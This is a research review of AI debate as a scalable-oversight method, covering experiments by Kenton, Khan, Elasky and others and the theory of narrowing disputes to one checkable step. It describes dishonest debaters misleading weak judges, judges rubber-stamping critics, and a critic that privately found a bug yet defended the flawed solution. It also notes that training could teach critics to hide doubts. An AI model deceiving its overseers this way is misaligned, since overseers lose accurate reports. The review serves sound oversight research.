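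The comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of hiding evidence from the judge, because adding the explanation changes at least three things at once. The debaters now know which answer is right and why. The judge can trust their quotes because a program has checked them. And the honest debater has an advantage it would rarely have with a QuALITY story, since the text was written to explain why its answer is correct, while the dishonest debater must find support in a document that contradicts its answer.

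A gain in the version with the explanation could come from better-informed debaters or from the judge's ability to check quotations. A third version, in which the debaters read the explanation but may not quote it, could separate these causes. If the gain remained, better-informed debaters would be enough to produce it, whereas if it disappeared, the judge's ability to check the quotations would be essential. With 128 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a sampling error of about eight points either way, so one pair of tasks can reveal only a large effect. Kenton and colleagues ran their significance tests on groups of tasks rather than on single ones, so their results support the contrast between the groups.

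One of the study's sample transcripts, from a consultancy about how long ago an AI first beat a professional at Go, shows the role of checking. The consultant has to defend 1996. The judge asks for the names of the program and the player, and a source. The consultant names a program called Handtalk, but gives no opponent or source and says that records from the period are hard to find. The judge correctly decides against the consultant, but does so because it has been evasive, without checking any facts. A consultant willing to invent an opponent and a newspaper report would have been harder to catch.

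The debaters in this kind of task may well know things that the judge does not, but they can't prove them. "Nothing hidden" therefore covers two situations that should be kept separate. In a logic puzzle, the judge has all the evidence. In a question about chemistry or the history of Go, the judge may lack a fact that the debaters remember from their training, and can't tell a remembered fact from an invented one. Debate's failure to help with factual questions could mean that judges need verified evidence for debate to help, which is a narrower claim than that debate only ever transmits information.

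Studies using QuALITY allow a second comparison between judges with and without the text. Debate did not help the judges in Parrish and colleagues' study, who could look through the story, but it did help those in Michael and colleagues' study, who could not. Arnesen and colleagues list three reasons that Michael and colleagues gave for the different outcomes: their debates could run longer, the judge could ask questions, and the judge had no access to the story. Later results count against the first two. Kenton and colleagues found that the number of rounds made no significant difference, and they cite Khan and colleagues' finding that letting the judge ask questions brought no improvement. Access to the story is therefore the most likely reason, though Parrish and colleagues also compared debate with a different baseline than Michael and colleagues did.

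### Stronger debaters and altered procedures

On QuALITY, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. This would make sense if debaters help by supplying evidence, since a better debater finds better passages. If so, the effect should be weaker when the judge already has all the evidence.

Kenton and colleagues tested this with five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without a choice among four drafts. The debaters met in 512 pairings of one speech each, judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro, and their wins determined their Elo ratings. On the tasks with a hidden text, debaters with higher ratings led to more accurate verdicts. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, both the ratings and the judge's accuracy varied less between debaters. They suggest that the judge depends more on the debaters when it can't see the text, and conclude that the trend found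 on QuALITY may not carry over very robustly to other tasks.

Every debater won more often when it defended the right answer, and this advantage was especially clear on the tasks with nothing hidden from the judge. But a judge who can see the whole problem often knows the answer before anyone speaks, so it will tend to side with the honest debater whatever the two of them say. The honest side's advantage on these tasks partly measures what the judge already knew. It doesn't show that the debate taught the judge anything, so it isn't good evidence against the view.

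Kenton and colleagues also changed the procedure in several ways to see whether a different setup would rescue debate:

| Change | Effect on judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One round instead of three | No significant effect |
| One draft per speech instead of the best of four | No substantial drop |
| Six worked examples for the judge | No significant improvement |
| Judge writes out its reasoning before answering | No effect, or a drop |
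| Debaters speak in turn instead of at the same time | No significant difference |
| Each question judged in both orders | No significant difference in the average |

The lack of benefit from extra rounds is the result that best fits this view. If the judge needs evidence, both sides can present their best evidence in an opening speech. Rebuttal gives debaters a chance to expose errors in each other's reasoning, but with these models it had no measurable benefit on either kind of task.

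More surprisingly, judges did no better, and sometimes worse, when they reasoned in writing. Kenton and colleagues guess that a weak judge that works through the problem follows its own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. If so, the weak judge either defers to the debaters or ignores them, rather than weighing their arguments as the original proposal requires.

They describe two of these results as mildly bad signs for training models with debate. Neither picking the best of four drafts nor adding rounds made judges more accurate. Picking the best draft stands in for the pressure of training, and the extra rounds are where a trained debater would be expected to use its skill.

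### When the model chooses which answer to defend

In the experiments described so far, the experimenters assigned each model an answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which a model chooses an answer and defends it unopposed, and open debate, in which a second copy of the model argues against that answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the correct answer on 88% of the questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% of the text-only questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of the questions with images.

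In open consultancy, the judge was about as likely to accept the model's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, the judge accepted the model's answer less often, so the judge was somewhat less accurate when the model had chosen correctly and much more accurate when it had chosen wrongly.

This did not make the judge more accurate overall. On the tasks with a hidden text, judges scored higher after open consultancy than after open debate. On the others, the strongest judge scored about the same in both, and weaker judges scored lower after open debate. The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose the model chooses correctly on a share q of the questions. Adding an opponent costs the judge a points of accuracy on those, and gains it b points on the rest. The overall change is

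(1 − q)b − qa,

which is positive only if b/a is greater than q/(1 − q). For q = 84%, the gain on the model's mistakes has to be more than five times the loss on its correct answers. For q = 88% it has to be more than seven times, and for q = 71% about two and a half. The better the model, the harder it is for an opponent to raise the judge's overall score, even if the opponent is very good at exposing mistakes.

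Overall accuracy matters, but so does whether a judge notices the stronger model's errors. Kenton and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most important job of a weak judge. If developers reward a model whenever it convinces a judge, a judge who accepts its mistakes as readily as its correct answers will reinforce both. Judges were clearly better at catching errors in debate than in open consultancy, including on tasks where they could see all the evidence.

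The opponent changed the judge's verdicts on the model's mistakes although it had no hidden evidence to offer, but this may not refute the view. The opponent may have shown the judge what was wrong with the answer, or it may just have contradicted the first speaker, which left the judge to fall back on its own opinion. Even a judge that ignored both debaters would accept fewer of the model's mistakes than one that believes whatever a lone consultant tells it. To tell these explanations apart, one would compare the judge's verdicts after an open debate with its verdicts when it answers the same questions alone. If the judge catches more of the model's mistakes after the debate without rejecting more of the model's correct answers, the opponent has taught it something.

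### What went wrong in the failed debates

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, their strongest judge, gave the wrong verdict even though nothing was hidden from the judge. Twelve were about the logic puzzles and twelve were about TruthfulQA questions.

In 11 of the 12 logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error, and in the other, the honest debater argued badly. The judge often chose the wrong side even though it had the whole puzzle and the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's reasoning.

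The twelve failures on TruthfulQA had more varied causes. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater found an interpretation that suited its answer. In two, the honest debater argued poorly. In another two, the dishonest debater got the judge to focus on only part of the question, and in one the judge made a logical error. Only one question required checking an outside source to decide.

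These transcripts support the view's prediction but not quite its explanation. According to the strong form of the view, when the judge has all the evidence, debate fails because the debaters have nothing useful to add. In the logic puzzles, however, the debaters often made useful points that the judge lacked the skill to use. A somewhat better judge, who still couldn't find the flaw alone but could recognise it when told where to look, might have gained from the same speeches.

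Kenton and colleagues examined only 24 transcripts, all from debates in which the judge reached the wrong verdict, so the sample can't show how often a debater's criticism prevented an error by the judge. The judge was also the same model as the debaters, so in a sense the model failed to follow an argument on these puzzles that it was able to make itself.

### Earlier and later attempts with nothing hidden

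Khan and colleagues had the same difficulty before they settled on QuALITY. They tried and failed to use debate to raise a model's accuracy on standard tests above what it scored alone, with everyone seeing the same question. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate was no better than direct answering in these experiments, but the judge was always the same model as the debaters.

That setup leaves few questions on which debate could help. A model that usually answers a type of question correctly gains little from a transcript in which half the speeches defend a wrong answer. If it usually answers incorrectly, the honest debater, a copy of the same model, can't make a good case. Debate could help only on problems where the model can recognise a good argument for the right answer but doesn't come up with it alone. Weaker judges were not much of an alternative in early 2024. On QuALITY, GPT-4-Turbo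 gained a great deal from debate, while weaker models gained little or nothing detectable, so a judge good enough to follow a debate was nearly as good as the debaters themselves.

Khan and colleagues hid the text from the judge, so the judge could be as capable as the debaters and still know less than they did. The team spent only a few weeks on the other datasets and trained neither debaters nor judges, so its failure there is weak evidence of a general limit on debate.

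A small replication later in 2024 used grade-school mathematics again, pairing correct answers with a hundred generated wrong answers and worked solutions. Seven models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, took part in single-round debates. The judges were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Debate beat consultancy only slightly and did not consistently beat direct answering. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

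These findings agree with Kenton and colleagues on both points, though they come from mostly different models. The study also found a possible reason why persuasiveness and truth might diverge. Judges seemed to favour debaters that were the same model or from the same model family. GPT-3.5 Turbo sided most often with itself, and Llama 2 7B with the larger Llama model. Kenton and colleagues suspected something similar when their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its abilities would suggest. If a debater's rating partly reflects its similarity to the judge, a higher rating needn't mean better arguments, and the problem would be worst where debaters have no verified quotations to support their case.

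Grade-school mathematics is an easy test of the view, though. Much of the difficulty is in carrying out a few steps correctly, and a judge who can follow a solution well enough to assess a criticism of it can often solve the problem. The view is most likely to fail on tasks where finding a mistake is much harder than confirming it, and neither experiment used problems chosen for this property.

Some tasks also fall between an information gap and a capability gap. Kenton and colleagues suggest giving one side tools, such as the ability to run code. A debater who runs a program sees its output and the judge does not, although the output follows entirely from a problem that both can see. To remain testable, the view has to count as evidence only information that does not follow from the material the judge has. Otherwise, if debate helped on such a task, a supporter of the view could call the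 output hidden evidence, and could say the same of any calculation the judge is unable to do, so the view would no longer rule anything out.

### How far the negative results reach

The judges had no practice at judging debates. Developers fine-tune models largely to answer questions, and choose fine-tuning methods using question-answering tests. Kenton and colleagues think this favours direct answering over weighing two opposed cases. They suspect that a small amount of fine-tuning on debates would be enough for debate to beat direct answering. This is a guess, but it is consistent with the logic puzzles, in which the judge was shown the right criticism and failed to act on it. It also gives a reason to doubt that the comparison was fair. The judges had the same lack of practice on the tasks with hidden texts, but the quotations helped them so much there that they still did better with debate.

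The debaters' training in honesty may also have made them poor defenders of wrong answers, but if so, debate should have looked more effective than it is. Kenton and colleagues would like to see the experiment repeated with models trained to be helpful but not honest.

The strength of the debaters may have mattered more. Gemini 1.5 Pro, answering on its own, was wrong on 16% of the text-only questions with nothing hidden. On the questions it got wrong, the debater assigned to the right answer was defending an answer it would not have chosen, and was unlikely to be able to explain to a weaker judge why it was right. Debaters that could quote from an expert's explanation or a story had better support for their arguments. Part of the difference between the two groups of tasks may therefore reflect how well the debaters knew the answers, and that part should shrink as models improve.

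All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Developers have since released much stronger ones, so researchers can now pair a judge that can follow an argument with debaters well above its level, which the early teams could not do. The decisive test in 2024 would have paired a judge of about GPT-4's ability with much stronger debaters, on questions where their accuracy differed widely when each worked alone, because another failure under those conditions would have been hard to blame on the models.

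In 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported gains from debate in experiments of roughly this kind, where the judge and debaters saw the same material and the debaters were much better at the task. This rules out the strong form of the view, that debate cannot help unless something is hidden from the judge. A weaker form fits the evidence better. It holds that debate's benefit is large and easy to obtain, even with untrained judges and ordinary debaters, when a debater can prove something hidden from the judge, and that otherwise the benefit depends on how well the debaters can find errors and how well the judge can confirm them.

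## The view that debate helps when the critic is a better checker than the judge

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues claimed that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checks what the critic says instead of summarising it. These conditions don't require hiding anything from the judge.

The claim came after earlier debate experiments had failed. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of the 16 conditions they tried on coding and reasoning tasks. Judges tended to accept a plausible argument even when both debaters were wrong, and reading the transcript made this more likely. The team also tried debates between two proposers. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post they rewrote in June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal explain that they gave this up because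 debaters whose reward depends only on their own answer have no reason to engage with each other. The May paper uses one proposer and one critic.

### The design

Elasky and colleagues used 976 code problems from CodeContests+, a collection of competitive-programming tasks in which a program has to pass hidden tests. They also used the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to produce the exact output grid. Software can mark every answer as right or wrong. The judge sees the whole problem and the whole proposed solution, but not the hidden tests or the target grid.

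After the critic declares whether it agrees with the proposer's solution, both models write two rounds of speeches, each without seeing the other's speech for that round. The prompts describe this as a collaborative review in which both models win if the solution is correct and the critic says so.

The main baseline is open consultancy. In two shorter conditions, the judge sees either the solution alone or the solution with the critic's stance and reasons, with no further speeches. Elasky and colleagues kept the solution the same across conditions where possible, so that differences between verdicts come from what the judge read about it.

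### Scoring the verdicts

An invented set of verdicts shows how far macro-F1 can differ from accuracy. Suppose a judge reads 100 solutions and gives these verdicts:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 70 correct solutions | 66 | 4 |
| 30 incorrect solutions | 18 | 12 |

Each kind of solution gets its own F1 score,

F1 = 2h / (2h + a + m),

where h is the number of solutions that the judge rightly labels as that kind, a is the number it wrongly labels as that kind, and m is the number of that kind it misses. For correct solutions this is 132 / (132 + 18 + 4), or 0.857. For incorrect ones it is 24 / (24 + 4 + 18), or 0.522. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.69. The judge's accuracy is 78%. A judge who accepted all 100 solutions would have an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

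If the judge in the table accepted 9 incorrect solutions instead of 18, its accuracy would rise by 9 points and its macro-F1 by 15. Macro-F1 therefore rises more than accuracy when a judge improves mainly on the rarer kind of solution, as happened here.

### Gains on three pairings out of five

Each pairing has a stronger debater and a weaker judge from the same developer. Qwen is Alibaba's family of models, and gpt-oss is OpenAI's family of openly released models. The numbers in their names give their size in billions of parameters.

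| Debater / judge | Task | Solution alone | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Debate beat open consultancy by 14 to 16 points on the first three pairings. The other two pairings showed no significant difference, though the experiment could have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing shrank to about 7 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the safer estimate.

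On the same three pairings, debate also beat the judge who saw only the solution, by 15 to 19 points, so the gains above don't come from comparing debate with a harmful consultant. Kenton and colleagues had found little or no gain over a judge working alone when nothing was hidden from the judge.

Judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the larger Qwen pairing, wrongful acceptances made up 16.0% of all verdicts after a consultancy and 8.7% after a debate. About 26% of the solutions were wrong, so the judge accepted roughly three in five of the wrong ones after a consultancy and one in three after a debate. Wrongful acceptances fell from 18.3% to 8.3% of all verdicts for Gemini and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus, while wrongful rejections hardly changed. Wrongful acceptance is the worse error in training because it rewards a flawed solution.

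Opus 4.5 had a different weakness. When it saw only the solution, it rejected correct solutions too often, and these wrongful rejections made up 21% of all verdicts. The consultant's explanation fixed this but raised wrongful acceptances from 16.0% to 27.7%. With a critic, wrongful rejections almost disappeared and wrongful acceptances rose only to 18.5%.

### The critic's lead over the judge

Even if a model is better at checking solutions than at producing them, debate may not help, because that gap compares the model only with itself and doesn't show whether the judge needs its help. All five debaters were better at checking than at producing, yet the judge gpt-oss-20B scored higher with the solution alone than its own critic did. It also scored higher than any other judge in the study under the same condition.

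The next table compares the two gaps. The critics' macro-F1 scores are calculated from the counts of right and wrong stances in the paper's appendix.

| Debater / judge | Debater solves | Debater checks correctly | Critic's macro-F1 | Critic's lead over the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 62.5% | 91% | 0.90 | +18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 60.5% | 78% | 0.74 | +12 points |
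| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 73.7% | 89% | 0.86 | +19 points |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 67.7% | 80% | 0.73 | −6 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 76% | 0.74 | +1 point |

Debate helped where the critic was clearly better at checking than the judge, and not elsewhere. Elasky and colleagues reject the gap between checking and solving as a predictor because it is large on all five pairings. But the size of that gap also fits the results, since it is 16 to 28 points where debate helped and 11 and 12 points where it didn't. Five pairings are too few to choose between the two predictors.

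A rerun with a different judge gives better evidence. Elasky and colleagues had the 122B model replace the 35B model as judge of the larger Qwen pairing's code debates. The solutions, stances and speeches stayed the same, so the debater's gap between checking and solving could not have changed, but debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge did about as well as the weaker one after a debate, but much better after a consultancy, scoring 0.805 compared with 0.692. The benefit of debate therefore depended on how well the judge could do without it.

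This result could also arise if judges simply copied the critic's verdict. On the three successful pairings, judges who had seen the critic's view scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1. If a judge scores about the same as the critic, its gain over working alone must be close to the critic's original lead, whether or not the judge checked the critic's claims.

### Checking and summarising

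Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read the judges' written verdicts and note whether each judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the code on an input or working out a puzzle's rule from the examples. The table gives the share of correct verdicts that contained such work.

| Debater / judge | Solution alone | Open consultancy | Solution and critic's stance | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
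| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

In the two pairings where debate failed, judges checked less once a critic had spoken. Each figure for code comes from 51 to 89 verdicts, and no person has confirmed the labels, but a drop from 82% to 31% is too large to be sampling error. The gpt-oss judge's score did not fall when it stopped checking, apparently because the critic's opinion was about as good a guide as the judge's own checking had been.

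One of the gpt-oss debates concerns Blocked Points, a task to find how many points on a grid must be blocked for a given number n. When n is 0, the right answer is 1, but the proposer's program prints 4. The critic disagreed with the solution and named this case in its last speech, although it thought the program would print 0. The judge could have traced the short program by hand. Instead it drew up a table in which the program prints 1 because of a special rule for n = 0, which the program doesn't have. The judge accepted the solution with 99% confidence.

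The paper's example of a successful code debate comes from the larger Qwen pairing. The task gives two numbers, n and s, and asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or the answer "No" if none exists. A node's subtree is the node itself and everything below it. The sum is smallest when all the other nodes hang directly from the root. The root's subtree then has size n and the other n − 1 subtrees each have size 1, so the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. The proposer's program rejected s as too small only when it was below n, so it gave wrong answers for values of s from n to 2n − 2.

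Given only the solution, the judge retraced the sample inputs and accepted it. After the debate, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the program returned a tree whose sum was 5, and rejected the solution. Elasky and colleagues present this as a critic supplying a check that the judge then carries out. In the full transcript, however, the critic's official stance was that the solution was correct. Its speech begins with what appears to be private working included by mistake. There the critic derives the 2n − 1 bound and finds that the program fails for n = 2 and s = 2, but decides to defend its stance because it interprets its instructions as forbidding a change of position. The judge ruled that the proposer and the critic were both wrong.

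The paper's showcase puzzle debate is similar. The critic raised an objection to a wrong grid, then dropped it and agreed with the proposer, and the judge confirmed the objection. In both cases the judge did check, and was right to overrule the critic. But the judge got the decisive idea from doubts the critic had set aside, and a critic trained to win would probably learn not to show such doubts.

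Two transcripts are too few to show how often judges are this independent. In the June post, Elasky and colleagues measure the judge's recall, the share of answers of a given kind that it identifies. For the larger Qwen pairing, recall was 0.875 on questions where the critic was right and 0.466 on questions where it was wrong. A judge that always copied the critic's stance would score 1 and 0. A judge that ignored the critic would probably also do worse on the questions the critic got wrong, since those tend to be harder. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping" much of the time, even though the prompt told it to verify the solution for itself.

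This is hard to reconcile with a checking rate of 98%, unless much of the written work doesn't affect the verdict. A condition that showed the judge only the critic's "agree" or "disagree" would reveal how much the arguments contribute, but the paper doesn't include one.

### A second consultant and further speeches

A debate uses more computation than a consultancy and gives the judge a second speaker to hear. To test whether this explains the gain, Elasky and colleagues ran consultancies with two consultants on the code problems. Each consultant solved the problem and defended its own answer without seeing the other's. With the larger Qwen pairing, adding the second consultant raised macro-F1 from 0.695 to 0.717, which is within chance. With the smaller pairing, the score fell significantly, from 0.694 to 0.638. Adding a second advocate evidently doesn't explain the gain from debate. But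 neither consultant was asked to assess the other's answer, so the control can't show whether debate works better than simpler ways of getting a strong model to grade a solution.

The speeches after the critic's opening made almost no difference. Judges gave the same verdict with and without them on 99% of questions for the Gemini pairing, 94% for Opus and 96% for the larger Qwen pairing. The speeches changed many verdicts only in the smaller Qwen pairing, turning 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, with no gain in macro-F1. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend stopping after one critique when the aim is a single verdict. They estimate that judging a puzzle this way with the Gemini models costs 13 cents, compared with 49 cents for a full debate.

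On QuALITY, too, debates with one speech per side had led to verdicts as accurate as those from longer debates. Neither result gives much evidence about the exchanges that Irving and colleagues had in mind, in which each reply changes what the judge believes. These critics gave their reasons when they declared their stance and could not change it afterwards, so their later speeches could add little. The paper also leaves open whether rebuttals are useful in training, where they might give debaters more varied material to learn from.

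### Mathematics

The May paper left out mathematics because a pilot had shown that a correct final answer can rest on an unchecked step. The June post includes mathematics, with more than 700 competition problems per pairing, scored by their final answers.

| Debater / judge | Solution alone | Open consultancy | Solution and critic's stance | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
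| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The post counts the larger Qwen pairing and gpt-oss as successes because debate beat open consultancy on both. But in all three pairings, the judge did worse after hearing a consultant defend its solution than after seeing the solution alone. Debate improved on the solution alone only for the larger Qwen pairing, by 5 to 7 points. For gpt-oss, debate avoided the harm from consultancy, but the judge did just as well with the solution alone.

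According to the post, the results are mixed because a judge must reach a certain level of ability before it will check claims, and that level varies by subject. This makes it hard to predict whether debate will work on a new subject. The paper advises developers to test this first by having people label a small sample of the intended tasks, then measuring whether the critic beats the judge on that sample and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

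### How far ahead the debaters can be

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) bears on whether debate helps more when the critic has a larger lead over the judge. It studied how the outcome changes with the abilities of the debaters and the judge. The study used 13 models that varied widely in general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. The models debated 20 questions from each of four sets that Kenton and colleagues had also used, including QuALITY and the PrOntoQA logic puzzles. The debaters had to take opposite sides, and the judge could not see the source text where there was one. Each model received one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater, based on the verdicts.

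On three of the four sets, generally more capable models were better judges but were no harder to judge as debaters. Engels and colleagues call this an expected result of the adversarial format, presumably because a stronger debater faces an equally strong opponent. On the fourth, BoolQ, ability made little difference in either role.

They then used the fitted ratings to estimate how well people could supervise very capable systems through a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. When the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate and 9% to 14% of the time in the three other games they studied, such as finding a backdoor in code. Debate's first place in this comparison, which Elasky and colleagues cite, means little. Its success rate is barely above the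 50% a judge would get by guessing, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

A critic's advantage in checking doesn't help, then, if the judge is too weak to follow the argument. This agrees with the second half of Elasky and colleagues' condition and with their finding that the smallest judge gained nothing. However, Engels and colleagues don't report how the judges did without a debate, so their ratings measure the quality of the verdicts but not how much debate improved them.

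### Objections and replies

Elasky and colleagues call their condition a well-supported hypothesis within five pairings, not a law. A random ranking of the pairings would put the three successes above the two failures one time in ten, so a trait unrelated to debate could fit the results by chance. In both failures, the critic was no better at checking than the judge and the judge stopped checking, so the data can't show that either factor matters on its own. Testing a strong critic with a judge that only summarises would help to separate them.

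All the pairings also come from one family of models. A reader of the post pointed out that a judge may follow a related critic more easily, but may also share its blind spots. Elasky and colleagues think shared blind spots are the more likely effect, and said they would test pairings across families.

The size of the gain from debate depends on the judge's prompt. The original prompt for code told the judge to trace the program on an example, to treat the proposer's defence as biased, to reject a solution only with a concrete failing input, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions for the larger Qwen pairing, the score after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774, while the score after debate rose only from 0.833 to 0.847. About half of the original 14-point gain therefore came from a prompt that lowered the consultancy score. With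 the simpler prompt and the 122B judge, debate's lead was 1.9 points and no longer significant. The gpt-oss judge did worse in every condition under the simpler prompt and still gained nothing from debate. Elasky and colleagues did not run this check on the puzzles, which produced two of the three successes.

In a comment on the post, Julian Michael, one of the researchers behind the 2023 debates between people, questioned the use of macro-F1. The measure favours judges who say "correct" and "incorrect" about equally often, and judges accept more solutions after a consultancy, so debate could look better even if the verdicts were random in both conditions. Elasky and colleagues replied that in the larger Qwen pairing on code, the judge accepted 79% of solutions after debate and 86% after consultancy. Random judges with those acceptance rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a gap of about one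 point, whereas the observed gap was 14 points. They also computed Youden's J, the share of correct solutions accepted minus the share of incorrect ones accepted, which is zero for any judge who guesses. Debate was significantly ahead on this measure for all five pairings that the post counts as successes, two of them in mathematics. Plain accuracy also rose, by 11 points on each puzzle pairing, 7.6 on code, and 2.5 and 5.0 on mathematics, so the choice of macro-F1 does not explain debate's advantage.

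Michael also complained that letting the critic agree makes the procedure a "scaffolded grader" rather than an adversarial debate, and that adversarial debate is what matters for supervising models nobody trusts. Elasky and colleagues accept the description. They let the critic agree, at Kenton's suggestion, to make the comparison with open consultancy as fair as possible. They want to train models on both this format and the adversarial one. In their planned version, the proposer and critic compete for reward when they disagree. When they agree, both lose if they are wrong and get nothing otherwise.

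The plan doesn't remove the difficulty with the existing results, which is that the experiments prompted the critic to help and didn't reward it for misleading the judge. Developers need a judge only when the critic may be dishonest. If they could count on the critic to be honest, they could use its verdicts directly, since on the successful pairings the critic alone was about as accurate as the judge was after hearing it.

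## The view that debate helps when an argument can be narrowed to a step the judge can check

Theorists of debate have proposed that the debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until it concerns a single step, which the judge can check without trusting either debater. On this view, debate suits tasks where a long argument breaks down into small steps and an honest debater can find the one that is wrong. Debate can then help even when nothing is hidden from the judge, who only has to be able to check one step.

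*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One debater submits a large change to a program, and the other claims that a function in it returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first debater traces the function on that input. The second disputes one line of the trace, which calls a library function. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge can check which version is running without reading the rest of the code.

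### Halving a calculation of 1,024 steps

Suppose Alice claims that a calculation of 1,024 steps ends in a certain number, and Bob says it doesn't. They agree on the starting values. Alice first states the intermediate result after step 512. If Bob accepts it, the mistake must come later, and if he rejects it, the mistake must come earlier. Alice then gives the result at the middle of the disputed half, and Bob chooses again. One such dispute might go like this:

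| Round | Alice gives the result after | Bob | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 512 | Accepts | 513 to 1,024 |
| 2 | Step 768 | Rejects | 513 to 768 |
| 3 | Step 640 | Accepts | 641 to 768 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | Step 663 | Rejects | 663 only |

Both sides accept the result after step 662, so the judge carries out step 663 and compares the outcome with Alice's figure. Each extra round doubles the length of calculation the debaters can handle, so twenty rounds are enough for a million steps.

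If Alice's final number is wrong, the disputed stretch always starts from a correct result and ends in an incorrect one. Whatever result she reports for the midpoint, this is also true of one of the two halves, and Bob picks that half. After ten rounds she is defending a single false step. If her number is right and she reports every intermediate result truthfully, Bob cannot find a false step.

The judge rules on one step, so a judge who gets 2% of steps wrong gets about 2% of such debates wrong, however long the calculation is. But this assumes the disputed step is typical. A dishonest Alice chooses where to put her mistake, and she will prefer the kind of step the judge gets wrong.

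### What the 2018 proof covers

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer the problems in the class P. With one adviser who proposes solutions, it can answer those in NP, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check, as with a sudoku. Adding an opponent who replies, and then further replies, extends the range of problems it can answer.

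Irving and colleagues proved that if longer questions may have longer debates, then for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play leads to the right answer. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation would take an extremely long time. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Another is counting the primes below an enormous number. Alice gives the total and the count for the lower half of the range, and Bob says which half is miscounted. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks for primality.

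The proof's most demanding assumption is that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the halving game, Bob must know the true result after step 512, then after step 768, and so on.

The judge must also check the final step correctly. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate that narrows a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long to an inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who knows some logic could confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises without knowing what the terms mean. They say it is an open empirical question whether people can do this reliably.

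Finally, each step must have only one correct outcome. If Alice simulates 1,024 coin tosses and reports heads every time, Bob can't show that any single toss is impossible, although the whole sequence is wildly improbable. Irving and colleagues left this case unsolved. They call the whole argument an analogy and don't expect real systems to handle all of PSPACE. The proof gives reason to hope that the debaters' abilities, rather than the judge's, will limit what debate can do.

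### Errors that neither side can find

With real debaters, the difficulty is that Bob may know Alice is wrong without knowing where. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano met this problem when they ran debates between people, many of them about physics. In an earlier phase of the work, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, looked for rules that would let evaluators get correct answers from experts in fields the evaluators didn't know. Dishonest debaters kept finding ways round the rules, and the team kept changing them. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), list the main changes:

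| Dishonest tactic or problem | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Avoiding precise answers and steering away from weak points | Debaters state explicit claims, and each round pursues one of them |
| Making true claims that together mislead | Debaters may also argue about which answer the claims support |
| Using an ambiguous phrase and choosing its meaning later | The opponent may question a saved copy of the debater, which doesn't know how the debate went on |
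| Raising the same question again and again | A debater pays part of its score to choose the next topic |
| Winning by claiming 99.99% when the honest figure is 98% | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

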